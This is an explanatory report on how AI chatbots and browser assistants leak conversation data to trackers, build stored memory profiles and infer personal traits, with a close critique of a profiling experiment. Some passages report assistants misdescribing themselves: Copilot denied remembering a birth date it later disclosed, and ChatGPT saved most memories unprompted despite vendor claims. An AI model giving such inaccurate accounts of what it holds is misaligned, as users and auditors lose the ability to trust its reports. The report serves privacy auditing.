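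- On ChatGPT, the cookie choice made no difference to one leak, but the type of account did. Google Analytics received conversation titles and addresses only from free users who were logged in.

The screenshots came from Grok's sharing feature. When a user shared a conversation, Grok created a public image of it for link previews, with message text in the image's description. If the user had accepted cookies, TikTok's tracker collected the image's address and description.

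Oliveira and colleagues found at least one third-party tracking service in each of the nine products. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists the products as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. *Tracking Conversations* found no third parties on the websites of Gemini and Meta AI. The results may differ because Oliveira and colleagues included Android apps, or because of how they defined a third party.

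Several companies have since changed their sites. Perplexity removed Meta's tracker in April 2026, shortly after users sued. During the research for *Penny for Your Prompts*, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting conversation titles. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after hearing from the researchers. The counts therefore reflect the spring and summer of 2026.

The percentages from these studies do not apply to browser assistants, because a side panel or extension may contain different trackers from the same company's website. The same mechanisms do apply wherever an assistant displays its chats in a web page that also loads trackers. If a person summarised a clinic's page in a side panel and later opened that chat on the vendor's website, the chat's title might well describe the medical result. How often this happens is unknown. Merlin, Harpa and MaxAI are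 browser assistants that contained trackers, which received data through scripts much like those on chatbot sites.

### Matching data to a recipient

An auditor who has intercepted a session may have thousands of requests to search, many of them unreadable at first. *Tracking Conversations* first decompressed the data and decoded common formats, such as base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The researchers then searched for values they had supplied or seen on the screen: the prompt, the account's name and email address, and the conversation's title and identifier.

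A plain search for an email address would miss a hash of it. The researchers therefore calculated how each value would look in upper and lower case, in several encodings and under eleven hash functions, and searched for all the results. They could do this because they already knew the email address. The method fails if a company encrypts the data in its own way or adds a secret value before hashing, so finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one.

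The choice of search terms can also affect which leaks a study finds. *Tracking Conversations* searched for single words such as "pregnancy" as well as whole prompts, and found that Claude's page title, which was sent to Intercom, contained a keyword from the prompt. *Penny for Your Prompts* counted only complete titles and prompts, and Claude is not among its 21 leaking platforms. Claude may also have changed in the weeks between the two tests.

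After finding a value, the auditor has to decide who received it. Vekaria and colleagues classified a request as first-party if its domain matched that of the assistant's own website, and as third-party otherwise. This rule is easy to apply but can mislead. For example, ChatGPT for Google's requests to chatgpt.com count as third-party, even though the user has deliberately linked a ChatGPT account.

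The later studies also looked at who owned each domain. *Tracking Conversations* used the term "platform party" for a domain that differs from the chatbot's but has the same owner. *Penny for Your Prompts* checked its ownership records against two public tracker lists, and 97.2 per cent of the records were confirmed by at least one list.

Defining third parties by ownership can miss what matters to users when the vendor is also an advertising company. Gemini's page sends its title to Google Analytics, but *Tracking Conversations* correctly records no third party under this definition because Google owns both. A user who worries about advertisers may care more about which part of Google can use the data than whether it left the company, and intercepted traffic cannot show which part can use it. LeakyLM excluded Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI because their makers are both chatbot vendors and trackers.

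Intercepted traffic shows what a tracker received but not what triggered the transfer. To find the cause, *Penny for Your Prompts* used VisibleV8, a modified Chromium that logs what each script on a page reads and sends. The study tested five actions separately on nine of the leaking platforms: sending a prompt, opening an older chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button.

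Six platforms leaked a prompt or title as soon as the user sent a prompt, and all nine did so when the user opened an older chat. The numbers differ largely because a tracker's first report often goes out before the chatbot has generated a title. A test that stopped after one prompt would therefore have missed the titles on QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn. Only Writesonic leaked data when the user deleted a chat, sending the chat's title to Google Analytics.

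The logs also showed that Google Analytics usually got page titles from the browser's standard title property, while Meta's script searched the DOM for the title element and copied its text. A privacy tool that disguised only the title property would not have hidden the title from Meta's script. The researchers linked reading a title to sending data when the same script did both and the title appeared in the outgoing request. This is much stronger evidence than a tracker's presence on the page.

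### Trackers that use the vendor's own servers

All these methods work less well when a vendor routes tracking data through its own domain. Microsoft Copilot sends Clarity's data to an address on copilot.microsoft.com, and ChatGPT sends data to chatgpt.com with fields that belong to the analytics services Datadog and Statsig. An auditor who sorts requests only by domain would mistake both for ordinary product traffic, and ad blockers that rely on lists of domains can miss them for the same reason. *Tracking Conversations* identified the tracking data by examining the contents of the requests. In Copilot's requests, it found message identifiers and the order of the messages, but no readable conversation text.

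A vendor can also send data directly from its server to an advertising company. These transfers bypass the user's browser, so neither an ad blocker nor an auditor monitoring traffic on a laptop can detect them. LeakyLM found indirect evidence of such transfers in settings that websites sent to the browser. Claude's settings listed eleven outside services, including Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google, that were to receive events from Anthropic's servers if the user accepted non-essential cookies. The settings for Meta's tracker allowed it to receive the user's email address and country but blocked the conversation's title.

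After the user's third message in a Grok session, the browser sent the conversation's address and title to a server running Google's tag-management software. Downloaded settings directed that server to pass the event to Meta and TikTok, along with cookies from both companies. The researchers observed the first transfer but had to infer the second. The settings are good evidence of what the company planned to send, but it could have changed or disabled the transfer on its server.

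The same uncertainty applies to the extensions. Nine of the ten send the user's question to the vendor's server, and the vendor could share it with an analytics company from there without putting tracking code in the extension. Monitoring the browser's traffic would not detect this sharing.

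## How browsing and chat become a stored profile

Many assistants keep information about a user and reuse it beyond one conversation, which vendors call memory. A user who has mentioned a nut allergy once, for example, does not have to mention it again. A vendor could instead discard a page as soon as the model has answered a question about it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) names seven chatbots that have memory, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and reports that all but Mistral's turn it on by default.

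### From visited pages to a remembered fact

Most vendors don't disclose how their assistants' memory works, but Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code. The process is therefore easiest to follow in Smart Window, an optional Firefox mode with a built-in assistant. Mozilla rewrote parts of the code during 2026, so some of the steps below come from earlier versions.

According to Mozilla's May 2026 help page, *Memories in Smart Window*, Firefox's first run covers up to 60 days or 3,000 items of existing browsing history, including pages opened in ordinary windows. Later runs can follow once the user has visited 30 new pages or sent ten new messages. In the December version of Mozilla's code, Firefox groups visits, searches and chat messages made close together into sessions. A simple rule then drops any session with no searches, usable page titles or meaningful chat.

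Firefox sends the remaining records to a Mozilla server, where a language model turns them into short statements. In the March version of its instructions, Mozilla told the model to write four to ten words per statement and to base each one on at least three similar records. The model also had to write "shops for" instead of "bought" unless the records explicitly showed a purchase. In Mozilla's example, looking at vegan recipes and vegan restaurants might produce the memory "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine". That is a small inference, since the person may have been planning dinner for a vegan friend.

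The model then removes statements about sensitive subjects such as health, money, legal trouble, politics and religion. In the March version, this filter ran after the statements were written, so the titles of pages about an illness could reach the server even if no memory of them was saved.

The next step merges new statements with old ones. Under the March instructions, if a new statement meant the same as an old one, the old one stayed. This stops the list from filling with near-copies, but it can lose detail. For example, "Cooks vegan food without nuts" might be dropped because "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine" is already on the list. Firefox saves the remaining statements in a file on the user's computer. According to a November 2026 copy of Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, they expire after a limited period unless later activity suggests they are still relevant.

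A stored memory affects a language model's answer only when software retrieves it and adds it to the prompt, because the model answers from its training and the text it is given. In the January version of Mozilla's code, a model assigned the user's new message to one or more categories, and Firefox retrieved the memories filed under them. For example, someone who asks for a dinner recipe gets vegan ones because the browser has added a sentence about their diet to the prompt.

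Other systems search by meaning. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that converts each stored sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The system finds the sentences closest in meaning to the question, then adds the message before each match and the two after it, because a reply such as "the second one sounds good" would make little sense alone.

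### Transcripts, saved facts and summaries

An assistant can remember a conversation by keeping the transcript, saving individual facts, or writing a summary of many conversations. A transcript is best for answering a question such as "what did I say about the boiler?", but the assistant can recommend a restaurant with just a saved fact.

Wang and colleagues, who work for a company that develops memory software, favour keeping the original text because models make mistakes when they extract facts, and the mistakes accumulate as later extractions build on earlier ones. The argument is reasonable, though it is also the selling point of their product. However, keeping the original text is worse for privacy, because a transcript includes everything the user revealed unintentionally.

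ChatGPT uses all three. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. OpenAI introduced saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during conversations, in April 2024. A year later it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats. The June 2026 version maintains a broader picture of the user and shows its highlights on a "memory summary" page.

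The main advantage of this design is that it can update saved notes. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July is out of date by August, and if it isn't updated, ChatGPT might keep suggesting restaurants there. The new system is meant to change the note to say that the person went.

However, a constantly rewritten summary is harder to inspect than a list. According to an October 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary page may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Jarin and colleagues tested five chatbots and also found that visible memory showed less than the chatbots had retained. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as chats. ChatGPT may also use memory to word a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a query about restaurants, so a remembered fact could reach the company that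 runs the search.

### On the device or on the server

Chats stored on the user's own device can still be sent elsewhere, though vendors often present local storage as the private option. Vekaria and colleagues found that two extensions, Harpa and Copilot: AI Assistant, kept chats in IndexedDB, a database built into the browser that survives a restart. Both extensions sent all past chats along with every new question.

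With this arrangement, a vendor could personalise answers without keeping a profile on its server. It could also save everything it received, and intercepted traffic would look the same in both cases. If the user cleared the local database, later requests would contain less, but any copies the vendor had made would remain.

Firefox sends less at a time. It selects memories that seem relevant from a local file and includes them in the prompt, which goes to a Mozilla server and then to an outside model provider. The provider sees Mozilla's IP address instead of the user's. The browsing records used to create the memories have also left the computer once, though Mozilla states that it does not retain them.

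A profile stored on a server can sync between a laptop and a phone through the user's account. Firefox's memories could not do this as of May 2026. But server storage also means that the vendor holds the profile, and a breach of its systems could expose many people at once. A local file is mainly at risk from someone who uses or breaks into the computer where it is stored.

### Browsing memory in five products

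The next table compares memory or history features in four browsers, based on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* data-controls page, Microsoft's *Copilot Journeys*, and help pages from Mozilla and Google. All four browsers' features exclude private or incognito browsing.

| Product | What the feature uses | Where the data goes | Default | Date of vendor's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (closed August 2026) | Contents of visited pages | OpenAI's servers, or the user's Mac if it runs macOS 26 and the user chooses this | Off until the user opts in | July 2026 |
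| Firefox Smart Window | Browsing history, searches and chats | Mozilla's server for processing, then the user's device | Optional, within an opt-in mode | May to November 2026 |
| Journeys in Edge | Visited sites, time spent on them, the route between them, and Copilot chats | Microsoft's servers for summarising | Off at its 2025 launch | March to May 2026 |
| Page finder in Gemini in Chrome | Chrome browsing history | Synced through the user's Google account | Needs sign-in and synced history | December 2025 |

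Atlas had the most detailed published time limits. OpenAI's servers summarised each page, deleted its contents immediately and deleted the summary within seven days. The "browser memories" based on these summaries could last longer, but users could delete them, for example by deleting the related browsing history. One of OpenAI's sample memories recorded that a user was planning a trip to Big Sur and named several of the websites they had consulted.

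OpenAI designed filters to keep medical records and other private data out of these memories. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* reports that Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that Atlas had still saved details about sexual and reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor. The filters may have missed these details because looking up a clinic does not create a medical record, though it can reveal similar information. One person's test cannot show how often the filters failed.

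The closure of Atlas did not settle what happened to its stored memories, which were separate from ChatGPT's own. OpenAI warns former users not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes its data. ChatGPT's newer browser tool is an extension for Chrome. According to OpenAI's developer documentation in June 2026, Codex, the company's agent software, could use relevant saved memories while working in Chrome if the user had memory turned on.

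Edge's Journeys feature turns past browsing into short summaries that help a person resume a task. Windows Central reported that it launched off by default and only in the United States. Microsoft kept Journeys after ending Copilot Mode, and Gear Briefly (2026) lists it among the features in Microsoft's May 2026 update. Microsoft excludes banking and healthcare sites, account numbers and sensitive topics from the summaries.

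Ordinary Copilot chats can also store information from the pages a user views. Microsoft states that Edge saves only the prompt and Copilot's response to the conversation history, never the browsing context. But if the user asks Copilot to summarise a blood test, the saved response contains the results.

Google's features are spread across several products. The one in the table lets a person ask Gemini for "the article I was reading this morning". A separate Chrome feature, if the user turns it on, stores the contents of pages on the user's computer as well as the titles and addresses in an ordinary history, according to a February 2025 copy of Google's *Search your browsing history in Chrome with AI*. The Gemini app also has a memory of past chats, which was on by default when Google introduced it in 2025, Engadget reported in *Gemini will remember more (or less) of what you say*. With the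 user's permission, Gemini in Chrome can add data from other Google apps, according to Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* (June 2026).

Comet is not in the table because neither the Zenity Labs analysis nor the November lawsuit establishes what Perplexity stores about a person or for how long. Both concern what the browser can read and send.

### What ended up in ChatGPT's memory

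*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what a memory system keeps in practice, using data that 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated. The files recorded each time ChatGPT called an internal tool named "bio" to save a memory, so the researchers could match an entry to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the participants.

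Only 84 entries, about 4 per cent, followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the rest without a detectable request. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Dreaming* post, which describes saved memories as dependent on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI was more accurate in its help pages, where it warned that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted.

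The paper lists only English trigger words, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. A second study suggests this made little difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still classified 95 per cent of the entries as automatic.

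What the software selects to remember matters more than whether it does so automatically, since users may welcome an automatic memory. In Firefox, all memories would count as automatic, because as of May 2026 users could not ask the assistant to create one.

Dash and colleagues reported that 28 per cent of entries contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Seven per cent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI said in its guidance at the time that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. The percentages are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the entries. On a sample of 100 entries, two human annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time but with the model only 74 per cent.

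The 28 per cent figure probably also understates the share of entries that are legally personal data. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a note that "the user wants to learn Spanish" relates to the account's owner even if it contains no name. The figure is better read as the share of entries that looked obviously personal.

Fifty-two per cent of the entries described a mental state. Most of these recorded a wish or preference, but one example in the paper recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A conventional advertising profile might record an interest in job advertisements but not the worry behind it.

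The paper's claim that 84 per cent of memories came directly from what users had said is based on word overlap, which its methods section defines as the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages and earlier memories. A memory can reuse a person's words and still misrepresent them. In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said, such as "User likes Nirvana" after a request for similar bands.

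Zaman and Hoque argue that memory also turns passing complaints into lasting traits. In one of their examples, altered to protect the user, a question about symptoms became a record that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The risk is real, but their figures do not show that memory concentrates health information. They report health disclosures in 41 per cent of memory entries and 21 per cent of conversations, but the same model scored 82 per cent of the entries as containing no personal health data. By that score, only 18 per cent of entries disclosed anything about health, slightly less than the share of conversations. Symptoms also made up a smaller share of the health disclosures in memory than in the chats.

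Both studies describe the older list of saved memories. By September 2026 OpenAI had made the summary the default, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find memory entries in the data users can export. If the entries are gone, outside researchers cannot repeat either study on the current system.

### Inferring what nobody stated

A profile can also contain traits that the user never mentioned. A language model has learned from its training text which words, places and habits tend to go together, so it can infer a user's likely age, home town or income from other details.

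Robin Staab and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Beyond Memorization*, using comments by real Reddit users. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. GPT-4, the best model they tested and now several generations old, guessed correctly on its first attempt about 85 per cent of the time.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) profiled people using only the adverts they had been shown, not comments they had written. A browser extension recorded more than 435,000 adverts on the Facebook pages of 891 Australian volunteers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, then guessed the person's traits from the adverts in each browsing session and wrote a short explanation. Finally, it combined the explanations into one profile.

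The model predicted traits including education, employment and party preference better than guesses based on census figures. It matched or beat human judges at less than a two-hundredth of the cost, and even a single session could be informative. It succeeded partly because Facebook's software selects adverts by predicting what each person will respond to, so the model could infer some of Facebook's existing profile of a person from the adverts they were shown.

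An extension that copies a whole page can copy its adverts too, though the study does not show that any assistant vendor uses adverts to profile people. The last stage of the method resembles a memory system. The model built the final profile from its earlier explanations without returning to the adverts, so a mistake in one session could carry through to that profile.

A worked example shows how quickly weak clues add up, and how easily they mislead. Suppose 2 per cent of an assistant's users are pregnant, and one user visits pages about morning sickness, foods to avoid in pregnancy and maternity leave. A likelihood ratio measures how much more common a visit is among people who have a trait than among people who do not. Let the ratios for the three pages be 5, 4 and 3. The calculation converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies by each ratio and converts back:

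- Starting odds: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0204
- Odds after three visits: 0.0204 × 5 × 4 × 3 ≈ 1.22
- Probability: 1.22 ÷ (1 + 1.22) ≈ 0.55

The estimated chance that a user is pregnant rises from 2 per cent to 9 after the first page, 29 after the second and 55 after the third. In a group of 10,000 users, 200 would be pregnant. If 60 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the other 9,800 visited all three pages, those visitors would include 120 people who were pregnant and 98 who were not.

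Multiplying the ratios assumes that visits are independent within each group. Among people who are not pregnant, for instance, reading the first page must not make someone more likely to read the second. Real visits are rarely independent, because one page links to the next, and a man whose sister is pregnant may read all three in an evening.

Each later ratio should therefore measure only what a visit adds to the earlier ones. If everyone who opens the first page goes on to the other two, pregnant or not, the extra visits add nothing and the probability stays at 9 per cent. If the second and third ratios fall to 1.5 and 1.2, the probability rises to about 16 per cent, far below 55. Requiring three similar records, as Firefox did in March, does not solve the problem, because three clicks from one search could be enough. Mozilla's filter should remove a statement about pregnancy, but the same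 arithmetic applies to statements about changing jobs or taking up a sport.

Even a 55 per cent probability leaves a 45 per cent chance of error, which a memory that reads "Expecting a baby" does not show. The March version of Firefox scored each memory from 1 to 5, but the score reflected how strong and recent the evidence was, not how likely the memory was to be true.

A wrong inference can hurt someone even though it reveals no secret. A woman who has recently miscarried might read the same three pages and then receive answers written for an expectant mother. A parent who saw such an answer on a family computer might well believe she was pregnant, and she would have to deny it even though she had never told anyone she was.

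## How profiles change answers, and how to test for it

When an assistant's software adds a stored fact to the prompt, the model uses it much as if the user had just typed it. The user sees the answer but not the added fact.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a stored profile can lead to a bad answer. A user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague's farewell dinner, and the assistant wrongly records that the user is a strict vegetarian. Three weeks later the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant leaves out the beef and warns them about their diet. That mistake is easy to notice, but someone recorded as rich might see only expensive hotels and never learn that the assistant had left out cheaper ones.

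Personal context may also change answers that it should not affect. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) placed strangers' old chats before 514 questions from a standard knowledge test. On 23 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without the chats. Ten more runs without the chats would also have produced some new answers, so the chats caused only part of this. The study also had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users put 13 questions to their own accounts, nine of them requests for recommendations. Tesla appeared in 35 per cent of the users' answers to the question about which companies to recommend, compared with 93 per cent of answers from the same models without any user history. Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, because a consumer app adds its own instructions to the prompt.

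Intercepted traffic does not show what a vendor's server adds to the prompt, so an auditor has to plant facts about an invented user, ask the assistant questions and infer from its answers what was added. This is difficult because an assistant that mentions a planted interest, such as horses, could be guessing or drawing on a stored profile, an earlier message in the same chat or the page open beside it.

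Models often guess details about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of the claims about the person had no support in the three facts. The rate ranged from 27 per cent for presents to 59 per cent for flats, which are hard to describe from so few facts without inventing details. Still, a confident and specific answer about a user is weak evidence that the assistant has stored anything.

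### The prompting experiment

Vekaria and colleagues designed the main test of profiling by browser assistants, alongside their 200-run study of data collection. They invented a deliberately narrow persona, a rich millennial man from southern California who likes equestrian sport. They told their university's news page that a chatbot with no information about a user tends to suggest hiking or a nice dinner for a holiday, so a suggestion of polo would be hard to attribute to chance.

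The researchers revealed five facts about this man and paired each with a test question. In one part of the experiment they stated the facts outright, and in two others they only visited web pages that hinted at them.

| Attribute | Fact stated outright | Pages that hinted at it | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Lives in Beverly Hills | Clubs in Los Angeles; Beverly Hills residents' page | Do I live in Southern California? |
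| Age | Born on 22 May 1989 | 1980s pop culture; the ages of millennials | Am I born in the 1980s? |
| Gender | A working man about to become a father | Athletic training; work and modern fathers | Am I a male? |
| Wealth | Owns a $100 million mansion, a private jet and a casino | Classic cars; homes in Beverly Hills | Am I rich? |
| Interests | Enjoys polo, bronc riding and horse racing | Training for polo players; a horse-racing calendar | Do I like equestrian sports? |

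With each test question, the researchers instructed the assistant to act as "an intelligent investigator" and answer only yes or no, based on what it knew about the user. After the fifth question, they asked all five again in a single message. Finally, they asked for the top three activities that the user would include in a holiday, based on what the assistant had learnt. They counted this last answer as personalised if at least one activity was clearly equestrian.

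The experiment had four arms:

- **Control.** The researchers revealed nothing and asked each question in a new tab.
- **Search.** They typed each fact into Google as part of a longer query, such as how life in Beverly Hills differs from life elsewhere in Los Angeles. If the assistant did not respond to the search automatically, they typed the same text into its chat. They then asked the matching test question in the chat.
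- **Browse.** They visited the ten pages, scrolled and clicked a fixed set of links, without using the assistant until the questions at the end.
- **Summarise.** They visited the same pages in the same way, but had the assistant summarise each one.

In the last three arms, the team asked the assistant the combined question and the holiday question twice, once in the tab where everything else had happened (the in-context test) and once in a new tab in the same browser session (the out-of-context test). Testing ten extensions in four arms made 40 experiments. The team repeated each prompting experiment three times and reported the majority answer.

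### Results by assistant

The next table lists the attributes for which each extension answered yes. The "search, new tab" column comes from the combined question, and the other columns come from the five separate questions.

| Assistant | Control | Search | Search, new tab | Browse | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | Age, interests | All five | All five | Age, interests | Location, interests |
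| Monica | Age, interests | All five | All five | Age, interests | Age, interests |
| ChatGPT for Google | None | All five | All five | None | None |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | None | All five | All five | None | Location, interests |
| Merlin | None | All five | Age, gender, interests | Interests | Interests |
| Harpa | None | All five | None | None | None |
| MaxAI | None | All but gender | None | Age, interests | None |
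| Wiseone | None | All but gender | None | None | None |
| Perplexity | None | None | None | None | None |
| TinaMind | None | None | None | None | None |

Six extensions answered yes to all five separate questions after the searches, but only four still did so in a new tab. Only those four suggested an equestrian holiday activity there. TinaMind gave no positive result in any test. Perplexity's only positive result was an equestrian suggestion after summarising pages while logged out.

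In the preprint, Vekaria and colleagues report that four extensions (Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot: AI Assistant) profiled the user on every attribute. In the appendix to the published version, they name only Monica and Sider. Keeping these two is awkward, because the preprint's control arm gives more reason to doubt the finding for them than for any of the others.

### Positive answers without any facts

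In the control arm, where they had received no information about the persona, Sider and Monica both answered yes to the questions about age and equestrian sport. Both also suggested an equestrian activity for the holiday. The same answers in other arms are therefore not evidence of profiling, even though they are correct for the persona.

Vekaria and colleagues suggest that the two assistants may treat a question as a clue about the person asking it. Someone who asks whether they like equestrian sports is more likely than most people to like them. Leftover data is another possibility. Some extensions accepted only Google or Apple accounts, so the team reused an experimental Google account. They deleted its history between tests but acknowledged that a vendor's server might keep its own copy. However, data left over from the search arm should also have produced yes answers on location, gender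 and wealth, and it did not. The assistants may also have guessed, which the instruction to play an investigator encourages.

This leaves three useful attributes for Sider and Monica. Both answered no on location, gender and wealth in the control arm and yes in a new tab after the searches, which is good evidence that they carried facts from one tab to another. Copilot: AI Assistant answered no to everything in the control arm, the best result of the four. ChatGPT for Google did the same except for one yes on age, when the control arm repeated the questions together. Merlin recalled three attributes in a new tab, but only age and gender count, because it had a similar yes on interests in the control arm.

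The holiday question has a further problem. In the search, browse and summarise arms, the researchers asked it in the same tab as the earlier questions, two of which had mentioned equestrian sports. An assistant could suggest riding because the researchers had just brought it up. The control arm does not correct for this, because each question in that arm had its own tab.

Wiseone's results after browsing fit this explanation. The assistant answered no to all five questions about the user, then suggested an equestrian activity in the same tab but not in a new one. A fairer control would put the same questions in the same order in a single tab, without revealing any facts first. Asking the holiday question before anyone mentions horses would be simpler still.

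### What the search arm tests

Most of the in-context results show only that an assistant can follow a conversation. If a user says they were born in 1989 and the assistant cannot then place that year in the 1980s, the product is broken. Five of the ten extensions never responded to searches automatically, so the researchers typed the facts straight into their chats. Harpa's perfect score in the original tab also shows only that it could follow the conversation, since it recalled nothing in a new tab.

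The new-tab results do not show where the information was stored. Copilot: AI Assistant sent all past chats with every question, so it could answer correctly without a profile on the vendor's server. ChatGPT for Google sent questions to the user's own ChatGPT account, where OpenAI's memory feature could have supplied the facts. Harpa also sent stored chats with its questions but still answered no in the new tab, so sending the history does not guarantee that the model will use it.

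The preprint infers that Sider and Monica keep a profile of the user on the server. Part of the evidence is a smaller test in which the researchers searched Google for "I like apples" and then asked in the assistant's separate chat panel, "Do I like apples?" They also checked whether the panel retained the statement after they moved to another page. Sider and Monica failed to connect the statement and the question in either version, yet they recalled the persona's facts in a new tab. This suggests that the facts came from something other than the visible conversation. The inference is reasonable, but an auditor could test it more directly by signing in to the same account on a second computer. Any facts that reappeared there could not have come from the first computer's local storage.

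Where a profile is stored may matter less to the user than how it changes answers. In four products, a person who mentioned their wealth in one tab could receive an answer based on it in another.

### What browsing alone revealed

The browse arm was the closest test of the common fear that an assistant quietly watches a person's browsing and works out who they are, and its results give little support for that fear. Sider and Monica gave exactly the same answers as in their control arms. Five others, including Copilot: AI Assistant and ChatGPT for Google, gave no positive answers. Only Merlin, MaxAI and Wiseone showed anything new, and Wiseone's one positive result was the holiday suggestion discussed above.

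Merlin answered yes only on interests. If the team visited the pages in the order the preprint lists them, the last was a horse-racing calendar, which may still have been open when the questions began. Merlin could then have answered from that page, without using anything stored from earlier visits.

MaxAI's answers after the user had visited pages in silence seem more likely to reflect random variation than a profile. It answered yes on age and interests, repeated both answers in a new tab and suggested an equestrian activity there. But after the search arm, in which the user had stated every fact outright, MaxAI recalled nothing in a new tab. It would be strange for a product to keep what it had inferred from browsing but lose what the user had told it.

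The traffic measurements support this. None of the ten extensions logged ordinary scrolling, clicks or navigation, so they had no browsing data from which to build a profile. But the pages were weak clues about the user. Many people who look at houses in Beverly Hills cannot afford one, and millennials' parents also read articles about how old millennials are, so an assistant could have recorded all ten visits and still reasonably answered no.

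Summarising pages affected the assistants' answers more than browsing alone did. Copilot: AI Assistant answered no to every question in the control and browse arms. After summarising the pages, it answered yes on location and interests, gave the same answers in a new tab and suggested an equestrian activity. Its stored chats, which would have included the summaries, are enough to explain this. Sider started answering yes on location but stopped answering yes on age, which is hard to explain as learning. Among these extensions, the evidence for profiling from web pages mostly concerns pages the user had asked the assistant to read.

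### Why a "no" proves little

The response from Perplexity's assistant to the researchers stated that it did not retain earlier conversations or build user profiles. This may well have been true, and it fits the limited data the extension collected, but a model cannot reliably check its vendor's databases. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, warns that instructions and training shape an assistant's account of itself even before any memory is added to the prompt.

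In their tests of chatbot memory, Jarin and colleagues asked Microsoft's own Copilot (not the extension) directly for a user's birth date, and it replied that it did not remember the date. It then disclosed the date in response to a differently worded prompt. A test that asked only the direct question would have wrongly recorded Copilot as not holding the date.

TinaMind's instructions may explain its uniform "no" answers. One prompt that Vekaria and colleagues intercepted told the model to answer from a supplied document without adding its own interpretation. Harpa's instructions similarly told the model never to infer or guess. TinaMind did connect the Google search with the later question in the apples test, so it could use information from a search in at least some conditions. Its results in the main experiment may therefore reflect how the vendor told the model to answer rather than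 what information the model had received.

The yes-or-no format may add a bias of its own. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared questions that offered two named options with the same questions in yes-or-no form. In English, switching to yes-or-no form increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent across five models. The models favoured "no" in most cases even when the question asked whether they disagreed. Braun used passages from legal texts, so the percentages do not carry over to questions about a user.

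Some extensions refused to choose and replied that they had no information about the user. That is the most accurate answer an assistant without a profile can give, but in a yes-or-no format it counts as a failure to follow instructions. The correct answer in this format is also always yes, so an assistant would appear to profile users perfectly if it always agreed and to be completely private if it always refused.

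### What a majority of three can establish

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which is why the researchers ran each experiment three times. Taking the majority removes some of the random errors, but fewer than one might expect. Suppose an assistant knows nothing about the user and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly answering yes to a question in any one run. The majority is wrong if this happens in two or three of the runs:

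- Exactly two false answers: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096
- Three false answers: 0.2³ = 0.008
- Two or three: 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 10.4 per cent. But the experiment asked about five attributes, and the chance that all five majorities are correct is 0.896⁵, or about 58 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 42 per cent of at least one false attribute, so an assistant with no profile would often appear to have a partial one.

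The 20 per cent figure is illustrative and probably too high for most of these products. The eight extensions other than Sider and Monica gave no false positives on the 40 separate control questions. With a 10 per cent error rate per run, the majority result would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, or about once in 40 questions. In the browse arm, the same eight extensions produced three unexpected positives, one from Merlin and two from MaxAI. That is slightly more than chance would predict at this rate, but far too few to support a conclusion.

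The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one run to the next. If an assistant tends to treat each question as a hint, it will make the same mistake every time, and repeating the question will only make the mistake look reliable. Once the chance of a false yes is above one half, taking the majority answer raises it further, for example from 60 per cent per run to about 65 per cent. Sider's and Monica's control answers look more like steady bias than random noise.

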